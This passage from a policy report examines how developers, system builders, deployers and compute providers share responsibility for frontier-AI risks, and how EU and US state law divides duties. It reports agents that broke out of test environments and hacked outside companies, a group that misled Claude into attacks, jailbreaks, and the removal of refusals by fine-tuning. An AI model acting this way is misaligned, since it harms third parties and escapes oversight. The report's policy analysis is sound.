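| Evidence of a real attack | Victims, security companies and governments | The attacker's account, or the model's availability | Warnings to likely victims |

Retesting an open-weight model is still useful because the developer can decide not to release the weights of a stronger model, and others can fix vulnerable software before more attackers adopt the new method. Anyone with enough computing power can run the test without the developer's permission.

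A gain on a public benchmark should prompt a retest but can't replace one, because the gain may not carry over to dangerous tasks. AHE's results varied widely even between two ordinary benchmarks. The developer could first try the new scaffold on a small set of private tasks and run a full test only if the score rises noticeably. Testers will still need access to the old model to separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of a model update.

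### Fine-tuning access and time for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators who can only send a model requests can't measure what further training would add. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access to a model into three levels:

- **Black-box access:** evaluators send requests and read the answers. They may also get a version without refusals.
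- **Grey-box access:** evaluators can also see some of the model's internal values and fine-tune it on their own data.
- **White-box access:** evaluators can examine and change the model's internal values, and have more control over how they train it.

Measuring the effect of training on a dangerous task therefore requires at least grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable when users will also be able to fine-tune the model.

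Developers have reason to be cautious because a leak could reveal the evaluators' training data or a way around the safeguards. One solution is to let evaluators fine-tune the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

Evaluators also need time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week, well short of the EU Code's 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests. They would need to do both to find out what a determined user could add. But if testing takes longer, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the evaluators with results for an outdated version.

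More computing power can sometimes make up for limited access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring how differently a model treats two groups of people, but access to the model's internal values was decisive in detecting whether a developer had reported a false response.

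None of these audits involved dangerous capabilities, and "compute" meant the size of the auditor's own network, which had at most 200,000 parameters. The study therefore can't show whether a larger token budget would make up for a lack of fine-tuning access. A larger budget probably wouldn't if the missing capability appears only after training.

Goyal and colleagues also describe how limited access can be after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, so no amount of computing power would have let them test how it would behave with different tools or instructions.

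### A record that would settle the question

The January 2026 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues can now be checked, but it doesn't show how much a model gains after release because it combined progress in models with progress in scaffolds. A developer needs to know how much more people will get from the same weights.

SWE-bench Verified is also a poor benchmark for checking forecasts. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it had audited, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, below the predicted 87. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores.

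A better record would begin on the day of release, with the developer publishing its best score on a fixed set of private tasks. The developer would also publish a range for the best score anyone would get from the same weights 6 and 12 months later, with separate forecasts for inference compute, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Independent testers would then add the strongest methods published since release, test the model on the same tasks and report what this cost.

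If each range had an 80 per cent chance of containing the later score, about 16 out of 20 should contain it. If only 10 did, the developers would almost certainly be overconfident, because with independent forecasts and properly set ranges, a result that bad would happen only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

If the ranges for scaffolds proved narrow and accurate over several generations of models, developers could allow for later gains with a safety margin and retest on a fixed schedule. If later scores often exceeded the ranges, developers would have good reason to retest whenever someone published a major improvement. The agencies that hold restricted data would need to keep a separate record for it.

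## What developers, system builders and compute hosts can each see and stop

Retesting a released model helps only if someone can act on the result. The model developer, the downstream developer, the deployer and the compute provider each know different things about a finished system and control different parts of it. Holding one of them responsible for a danger it could neither notice nor prevent would be unfair and probably wouldn't make anyone safer.

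| Party | What it can see | What it can test | What it can change or switch off | What is different with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model, and the prompts and answers on its own service | The model, in any set-up it thinks of | The weights, the filters, a customer's account or the whole model | It can't see or change other people's copies |
| Downstream developer | Its own scaffold, tools and training data, and usually its product's logs | Its product | Its product's tools, instructions and customer accounts | It can also inspect and retrain the weights without the developer's help |
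| Deployer | Who uses the system, for what purpose and with what results | The system with real files and accounts | The system's access to files, tools and payments | If it runs the model itself, it also has to do the monitoring |
| Compute provider | Who pays and how much computing they use, and sometimes prompts and answers | The models it offers on its platform | A customer's account and rented machines | It may be the only outsider able to stop a copy |

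There are exceptions. On Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, AWS holds the prompts and answers that a developer would see on its own service.

The party that notices a problem often can't fix it. Suppose a bank's assistant starts sending payments to the wrong accounts. The bank can cut off the assistant's access to payments within minutes, but it can't repair a closed-weight model. The developer can retrain the model but may not hear about the payments unless the bank reports them.

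If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could retrain the model itself. It would also take on the tasks that eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists, including access controls, logging, monitoring and testing. A large bank may have staff for this, but a small firm may not realise that it is responsible for them. The developer can't help much because people can host open weights privately without sending any data back, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes.

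### GLM-5.2 outside its developer's service

In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind leading closed-weight models on hacking and biology tasks and refused none of the tasks SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it.

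Z.ai can put filters and account checks on its own hosted service, but these don't apply to downloaded copies of the model. Those copies keep their trained refusals until someone removes them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much protection the downloaded model still had. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran the weights on CAISI's own cloud servers and never used Z.ai's service. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a published jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round refusals). But it refused none of ten longer tasks that had it work as an agent to develop attacks on software. On sensitive biology questions, it gave full answers less often than other Chinese models but more often than the American ones.

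The hacking results suggest that GLM-5.2 responds mainly to how a request is worded. That may be why SaferAI saw no refusals, if its tasks didn't state a harmful purpose. CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and didn't test versions with the refusals removed.

CAISI's tests also show that who controls a model's outer safeguards depends on how the model is released. To measure what the American models could do, CAISI used versions that the public can't get, with the outer safeguards switched off. But anyone can run GLM-5.2 without outer safeguards, whether to test it independently or to attack someone.

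Closed-weight models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can change their models for every user once they learn of a jailbreak, while Z.ai can't change copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

Open models also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware group can. His objection is about deployers, who may have access to the same model as the attacker but lack the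 staff to act on what it finds.

The developer of an open-weight model has the most control just before release. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. The company also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

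Z.ai can't easily disclaim responsibility later by saying it had no control, because it knew what it had trained the model to do and chose to give up control. That doesn't make Z.ai responsible for every later use, or make the people who remove the safeguards blameless. The most natural division is for the developer to answer for its decision to release the model, including its forecast of what others would do, and for each later party to answer for what it adds.

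### The attack system built around Claude Code

Anthropic was in a much stronger position against the Chinese state-sponsored group that built a scaffold around Claude Code in 2025, because the group had to use Anthropic's service. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. It found that the group had targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

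The group was both the downstream developer and the deployer. It knew what its system could do and did not intend to tell anyone. Each victim could see only what happened on its own network. Anthropic could connect activity against different victims and then cut off the group's access to the model used in all of it.

The group had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so refusals alone weren't enough. When a model handles one request at a time, each may look like an ordinary security task. The developer can compare requests across hours and accounts, which is a good reason to expect it to monitor its service rather than rely on the model's judgment.

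However, Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and one detected campaign doesn't show how many others Anthropic missed. Outsiders also have little chance to check a developer's monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt, in which a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That system is separate from the monitoring of customers, but the result suggests that developers shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether their monitoring works.

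A banned group can also wait for a comparable open-weight model. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed-weight models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Closing an account is still worthwhile because it stops the current attack and gives possible victims time to prepare, but that time is getting shorter.

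### The faulty tests at Irregular

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of outside companies during hacking tests run by Irregular, a security contractor for the developers. The models should have stayed inside simulated networks, but the test environments gave them internet access.

Meta attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Irregular had notified Meta of the breach. Irregular said the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. It stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and that no problems remained open.

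Google's three cases dated from May, but Google confirmed them only in September, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google said that Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's system, so Google didn't regard the incidents as misalignment. It also saw no need to disclose them publicly, because the companies had suffered no harm. Google had told the companies, and a spokesperson said it had notified the authorities, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports.

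Irregular came closest to accepting responsibility for the set-up. In its August post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company wrote that its environments had "unintentionally" made internet access available. Johnson (2026) reports in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that Irregular blamed a human mistake and argued that a full test of hacking ability requires internet access. But The Record noted that the post didn't give the total number of incidents.

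The developers can reasonably argue that Irregular was responsible because it ran the test environments, but they also had some knowledge and control. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary of Anthropic's account, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the fault until extra monitoring revealed it. The tests ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its released models, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour.

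Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing records of its tests. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so the evidence went unrecognised for up to three months. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

To see how the two failures combine, suppose that 1 test environment in 100 has a faulty connection and that monitoring would miss 1 break-in in 10. If the two are independent and a model always takes the opportunity, then:

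risk with monitoring = 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000

risk without monitoring = 1 in 100

The contractor's mistake creates the risk, and the lack of monitoring makes it ten times larger. These numbers are invented, but they show why looking for the one party at fault can be misleading.

Developers have a good reason to remove some safeguards from such tests, because a filter that blocks hacking would lower the score, as OpenAI's filters did in Cursor's tests. But a monitor that stops a run only when the model contacts an address outside the test wouldn't affect the score of a model that stays inside. If a test needs some internet access, the contractor can list the permitted addresses in advance.

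Disclosure was also slow. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular informed all affected developers in late July, about two months after the Gemini incidents. The public learned of Google's involvement roughly seven weeks after that. An earlier warning could have led other developers using the same contractor to check their own tests. Contracts for these tests could state who checks the connection before each run, who watches the run, and how soon each side must tell the other about a breach.

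Since the incidents, Google has worked with Irregular to change its testing process, and Irregular has promised a white paper on containment. OpenAI wrote that the security around models has to advance along with their capabilities.

### Proposals for compute providers

Compute providers could act when a developer can't or won't. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for them: keeping AI systems secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

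Heim and colleagues argued that providers wouldn't need to read customers' data to do much of this. Providers can use information they mostly have already to tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much computation it has used. This information is well suited to detecting the training of a very large model, but much less useful for detecting misuse of a finished one, because an agent that repairs software and one that attacks it may use similar amounts of computation.

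Two years later, Goemans and colleagues considered three kinds of check that providers could apply to inference.

The simplest measure for compute hosts is to verify who the customer is, as banks do. This would make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name, and it would help investigators after an attack. Critics, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, say such requirements conflict with other rules, such as those on privacy. A state-sponsored group could probably also find a respectable-looking company to rent machines for it.

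Screening the content of requests would reveal more. If a customer uses a model the provider hosts, an automated system could scan requests and keep particular logs only when it finds strong signs of a specific misuse, such as work on a pathogen. AWS already handles the storage for some of Anthropic's models, so storage, at least, is feasible where customers accept it as a condition.

If the customer rents bare machines and runs its own software, the provider may have no readable requests to scan. Goemans and colleagues think screening such customers might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine is processing it. They doubt that screening on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable even with those advances. A hospital or law firm, for example, might refuse to use a provider that inspects its work.

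The third proposal is to watch for unusual patterns of use, such as a sudden jump in inference compute. This might work for easily misused tasks that benefit from long runs, like searching code for flaws, but only if the jump is large enough to notice. At the price AISI paid with DeepSeek V4-Pro, even a thousand runs of 100 million tokens would cost only about $1,200, which an ordinary company might spend on computing in a month. The signal will probably get weaker as prices fall.

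Goemans and colleagues consider the checks most promising in combination, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a provider has a million customers and ten of them are planning attacks. A content filter catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

| Check | Real cases flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter alone | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Content filter and a jump in computing, if equally accurate and independent | about 8 | about 100 |

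The provider's staff could investigate 108 customers, but hardly 10,000. In practice the signals wouldn't be independent, because a security firm testing a client's network both writes about hacking and uses a lot of computation. Knowing the customer helps, since staff could set aside an alarm that fits a verified firm's normal business.

Checks by compute providers would add most to safety for open-weight models, because the developer can't see how they are used. These models can be so large that many users have to rent hardware to run them. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on powerful cloud-based chips. But providers know least about what customers are doing when they rent out hardware, so although they could switch the machines off, they would often have no reason to.

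Checks by one company might only drive suspicious customers to another provider or lead them to buy their own machines. Goemans and colleagues list coordination between providers and the cost of screening among the unsolved problems, and they note that nobody has yet studied in depth whether these proposals are feasible. For now, it seems reasonable to expect a compute provider to know who its large customers are and to act on credible reports of an attack, but not to judge the purpose of every job, because it lacks the knowledge and often the legal right to do so.

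### What agent builders disclose and need to know

Companies that build agents publish little about how they test them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some of these companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

A builder may assume that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has already handled safety, while the model developer may assume that the builder will test the finished product. If neither publishes what it tested, a deployer can't tell whether anyone tested the model together with the builder's additions.

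Goemans and colleagues suggest that model developers explain their tests to builders. For the maker of a coding agent, useful details would include the scaffold, tools and token budget in each test, which safeguards were on, and which failures the developer already knows about. The builder could then concentrate on what it has added. It would also need notice before the developer changes a hosted model, since an update can make the builder's own results out of date.

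CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows how much such information can matter. Z.ai had published recommended settings and a prompt for mathematics questions. Without that prompt, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on the mathematics benchmarks. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had installed the model correctly and that a compressed version of the weights hadn't lost much ability.

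A builder could do the same for general ability but not for safety, because Z.ai had published no results on refusals, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of an agent. A company that wanted to connect GLM-5.2 to its staff's email would need to know how often this happens. CAISI found that published hijacking attacks never worked on the model, but that tailored attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the American models. Not every open-weight model gets a government test, so without the developer's figures a builder would often have to find this out alone.

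The law requires model developers to share some documentation, but developers also need information from the companies that build on their models. These companies are often the first to learn that a new tool has made a model much more capable, or that a safeguard fails once the model can make payments. If they tell the developer, it can repeat its tests and warn other customers.

A model developer can more easily tell a system builder about a flaw when the two have a contract. Moonshot could tell Cursor about a flaw in Kimi K2.5 because Cursor used the model through an authorised partnership. Moonshot may have no way to reach most of the other people who downloaded the weights.

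## How law divides responsibility along the chain

Moonshot's agreement with Cursor doesn't bind the many other people who have downloaded Kimi K2.5. A law can bind them too, but lawmakers first have to decide which duties each party has. Williams and colleagues describe three options for the EU and the UK. Policymakers could regulate downstream developers directly, require model developers to limit the risks of later modifications, or add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can claim compensation for harm.

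### Whom to regulate

If downstream developers have their own duties, a regulator can act against the company that made a risky change instead of waiting for the model developer to act. Well-meaning companies would also know what to check. With even a light duty, such as registration, regulators would know who is modifying which models.

The drawback is the number of companies involved. Many are small, and the cost of complying could push them out of the market, while others might ignore the rules because they don't expect them to be enforced. Williams and colleagues warn that if each company had to write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use), there might not be enough experts to write them or enough regulators to check them properly. A company that has only API access to a model may also be unable to find or fix the problem it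 has caused.

Model developers are fewer and richer than those who modify their models, and many already take some of the steps a regulator might require. They could test likely modifications, vet customers and withdraw access from those who break the rules. Williams and colleagues give the example of a ban on fine-tuning with more than 10 per cent of the original training compute unless the developer makes additional checks.

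Most of this is impractical for open-weight models. With closed-weight models, a developer that fears penalties might forbid useful modifications or store its customers' conversations for long periods. A company could also evade a ban on certain training data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

Tort law covers harms that nobody wrote a rule about. But someone who sues has to show that a developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm, which is difficult without knowing how the model works. Courts also develop the law slowly. Governments can issue guidance much faster, and it might influence what a court regards as reasonable care, but companies are free to ignore it.

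Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance in any case, and that any law on model developers require them to consider how others might modify their models. Duties for downstream developers could follow if modified models still cause enough harm. In early 2025 the group found few verifiable cases of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause.

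They also sketch a test for deciding which downstream developers should have duties:

1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly alter the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, the duties apply.
3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk? The duties then apply as well.

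A modifier with duties would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting who could use the model.

This test would cover someone who spends ten dollars on removing a model's refusals. A criminal who does so won't register, but a regulator would at least have grounds to act against a known company or person who publishes the altered model. The test works less well for accidents, because an insurer that weakens a model's safeguards without noticing hasn't altered them knowingly and may have no reason to suspect a problem.

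Williams and colleagues compare modified models with modified aircraft. A company that wants to fit fuel-saving winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. To get it, the company has to test how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, because a part that works well on its own can still make the aircraft unsafe. Regulators treat minor changes more lightly, but they may require a completely new certificate for a change such as a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software.

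The comparison with aircraft regulation fits a company like Cursor fairly well, because the company could show which of the original developer's safety findings still hold and test the rest again. It fits open-weight models less well, because regulators can ground an unapproved aircraft but can't take every copy of a model's weights out of use.

### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU mostly regulates model developers. Its AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name.

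The European Commission lists the main duties of model providers under the EU AI Act. Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

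A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is usually the provider of an AI system, a separate role with its own rules. The model provider has to tell that company what the model is for, what uses are allowed, how to connect the model to other software and what kind of data went into it.

This information may not be enough for safety testing. The European Commission's list for system builders doesn't include evaluation results, which belong in the documentation for the authorities. A company that needs those results may still have to ask the model provider for them. If the provider breaks its duties, the company can complain to the AI Office.

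Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A licence that requires large companies to buy separate permission doesn't qualify.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute:

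limit = original training compute ÷ 3

If a modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the modifier uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| What the modifier knows | Calculation | Limit (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train | 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 | 10²⁵ |
| The figure is unknown, and the model poses systemic risk | 10²⁵ ÷ 3 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
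| The figure is unknown, and the model doesn't pose systemic risk | 10²³ ÷ 3 | about 3.3 × 10²² |

The fallback can change a company's legal position. Suppose a company fine-tunes the model in the first row with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. This is well below the limit if the company knows the original figure, but above the fallback limit if the developer keeps that figure secret and the company can't estimate it. A model developer can therefore spare some of its customers extra duties by publishing the figure.

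Cursor says it used about three times as much computation on Composer 2 as had gone into Kimi K2.5, which is about nine times the limit. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is therefore very likely a model provider there. The insurer that fine-tunes a model on fifty letters is far below the limit. It also works through OpenAI's platform, and the European Commission notes that control over the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier.

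*General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, gives a similar example of a company that lightly fine-tunes a model for a customer chatbot and remains only a system provider. CMS advises such companies to record why their changes fall below the limit.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, such as the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too. The modifier then takes on all the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission within two weeks.

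Further training may also take a smaller model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If a company starts with another company's model, trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and adds 4 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. The guidelines count the computation behind any existing weights that a new model builds on, so the new model would probably be presumed to pose systemic risk even though neither company reached the threshold alone.

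### Why the Commission set a high limit

The European Commission wants most companies to be able to adapt models without taking on a model provider's duties. It also argues that a modification above the limit is large enough to change the model significantly, and that the original provider can't reasonably foresee its effect on systemic risk, so someone else has to assess that effect.

The limit is a share of the original compute, rather than a fixed number, because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of training examples. If the modifier trains all the parameters, their number cancels out:

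modification compute ÷ original compute ≈ new training examples ÷ original training examples

In effect, a modifier becomes a provider when it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 5 trillion. The threshold is a reasonable way to recognise a company that has largely remade a model, but it works poorly for finding dangerous modifications, because a small set of examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

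### What the rule leaves out

To see how small a harmful modification can be, suppose someone rents one powerful AI chip for a day and it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 1/290,000 of the 10²⁵ limit in the example. Yet researchers have removed a model's safeguards with only minutes of fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues make the same objection to compute limits in general, and add that a company can stop training just below the limit.

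Several modest changes can also add up to a large one, even if no company adds more than a third of the compute used to build the model it received. If three companies in turn each add 30 per cent, the final total is 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times the original.

Scaffolds and inference compute don't count under the one-third rule, because they involve no further training. This is true even of additions that make a model much better at hacking, such as Naptime's tools or a far larger token budget.

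The European Commission's count of training compute only partly covers distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The count includes the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, even data the developer later discards, but excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model could therefore gain much of a frontier model's ability while its official compute figure stayed fairly low.

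The original provider is still partly responsible for these additions. If its model poses systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk for as long as the model is on the market. Providers that have signed the Code of Practice must also consider foreseeable scaffolds and inference compute in that assessment.

The European Commission may also have some room to act against a small modification with a large effect. The test is whether the model changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission tells companies that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that stayed below that limit could fairly cite this statement.

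Other tests would cover more of the risk but cost more. Williams and colleagues think a clear gain in capability is probably a good sign of some risks, but nobody can measure it until someone has modified and tested the model. A large rise in inference cost could reveal some additions that involve no training, although any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

They suggest using compute as only one of several warning signs, perhaps set at 10 per cent of the level at which the law regulates the original model. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the worked example. A similar combination would improve the EU rule. The Commission could keep the one-third limit for documentation and add a separate duty for anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a model with systemic risk.

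### Enforcement since August 2026

The model providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, which probably includes many companies that modify models.

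Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission won't expect them to retrain those models where past steps can't be undone.

The Commission expected few modifications to exceed the limit at first and said it might change its approach as technology and the market develop. Composer 2, launched eight months after the guidelines, suggests that companies other than frontier developers can already exceed the limit.

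### California and New York

California and New York also use training compute, but differently. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York copied this definition almost word for word into its RAISE Act.

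The New York text, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that continues training someone else's model therefore probably has to add the original training to its own. Under the EU rule, it compares the two amounts instead, so the results can be opposite. These are invented examples:

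| Original training | Later training by another company | EU: does the modifier generally become a model provider? | California and New York: is the result a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | No, the addition is 22% of the original | Yes, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes, the addition is 300% of the original | No, the total is 2 × 10²⁵ |

How California's law treats someone who lightly fine-tunes a model already trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is less clear. It applies to anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, that might include a company that added one hour of training. A court could easily reject that reading, since the company did almost none of the training.

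The answer matters less for small companies, because California places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York now also uses revenue to decide who counts as a large developer. In both states, a small company that made an unusually dangerous modification to a model would escape those duties.

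New York's original law went further by counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The law applied only to large developers, and the legislature removed this provision before it could take effect. Under the amended law, a distilled model counts only if it passes 10²⁶ operations itself. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

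California had also considered stricter rules. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune an already covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This fixed limit becomes a smaller share of the original model's training compute as models grow. For an original model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, it is 10 per cent, while the EU rule would allow up to a third.

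According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 1047, the bill would also have required compute providers to follow certain procedures when a customer bought enough computation to train a covered model. Like the one-third rule, this requirement would have applied to large training runs but not to someone who rents a few machines to remove a model's refusals.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, which would have obliged developers to take steps against downstream misuse. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety policies and report incidents, but it doesn't make them liable for what others do with their models. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for violations. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to another California State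 Assembly analysis.

The duty to report incidents is narrow as well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, SB 53 didn't require a report. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law covers only certain incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and leaves out what a model does during an evaluation. The gap is odd because an agent that escapes from a test can damage another company's systems as much as one a customer is using.

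The EU's definition is broader on this point. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, among the incidents that providers of systemic-risk models must report. The Commission doesn't specify whether these include attacks by the provider's own model on someone else.

### Federal review before release

The US federal government has relied on voluntary review. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for examining models before release. It also required a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models".

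Unlike the compute thresholds, this approach could cover a model because of what it can do, even if its developer used little computation to train it. But the agencies must choose, like any other evaluator, which scaffold, tools and token budget to use, and outsiders can't check a classified method. A company that adds a powerful scaffold after the review may also have no reason to volunteer for another review.

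Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. To cover the fine-tuning, tools and compute added to a model, these audits would have to examine the products built on it, including those that other companies sell.

### Liability after harm

Most of these rules apply before anyone has been hurt. After someone is hurt, the one-third rule doesn't determine who pays, because the European Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability.

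The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. In some cases, courts can order the company to disclose evidence or can presume a defect, which makes it somewhat easier to sue a developer that keeps its work secret.

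Under the directive, the manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built into it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

Imagine an app that tells patients how much of a medicine to take. One company trained the model, and another connected it to a database of medicines and sells the app:

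- If the database lists a dose in the wrong unit, the app company is liable. The model developer can argue that the fault lay in the design of the app.
- If the model misreads a correct entry, the patient may have a claim against both companies and can seek the full amount from either.
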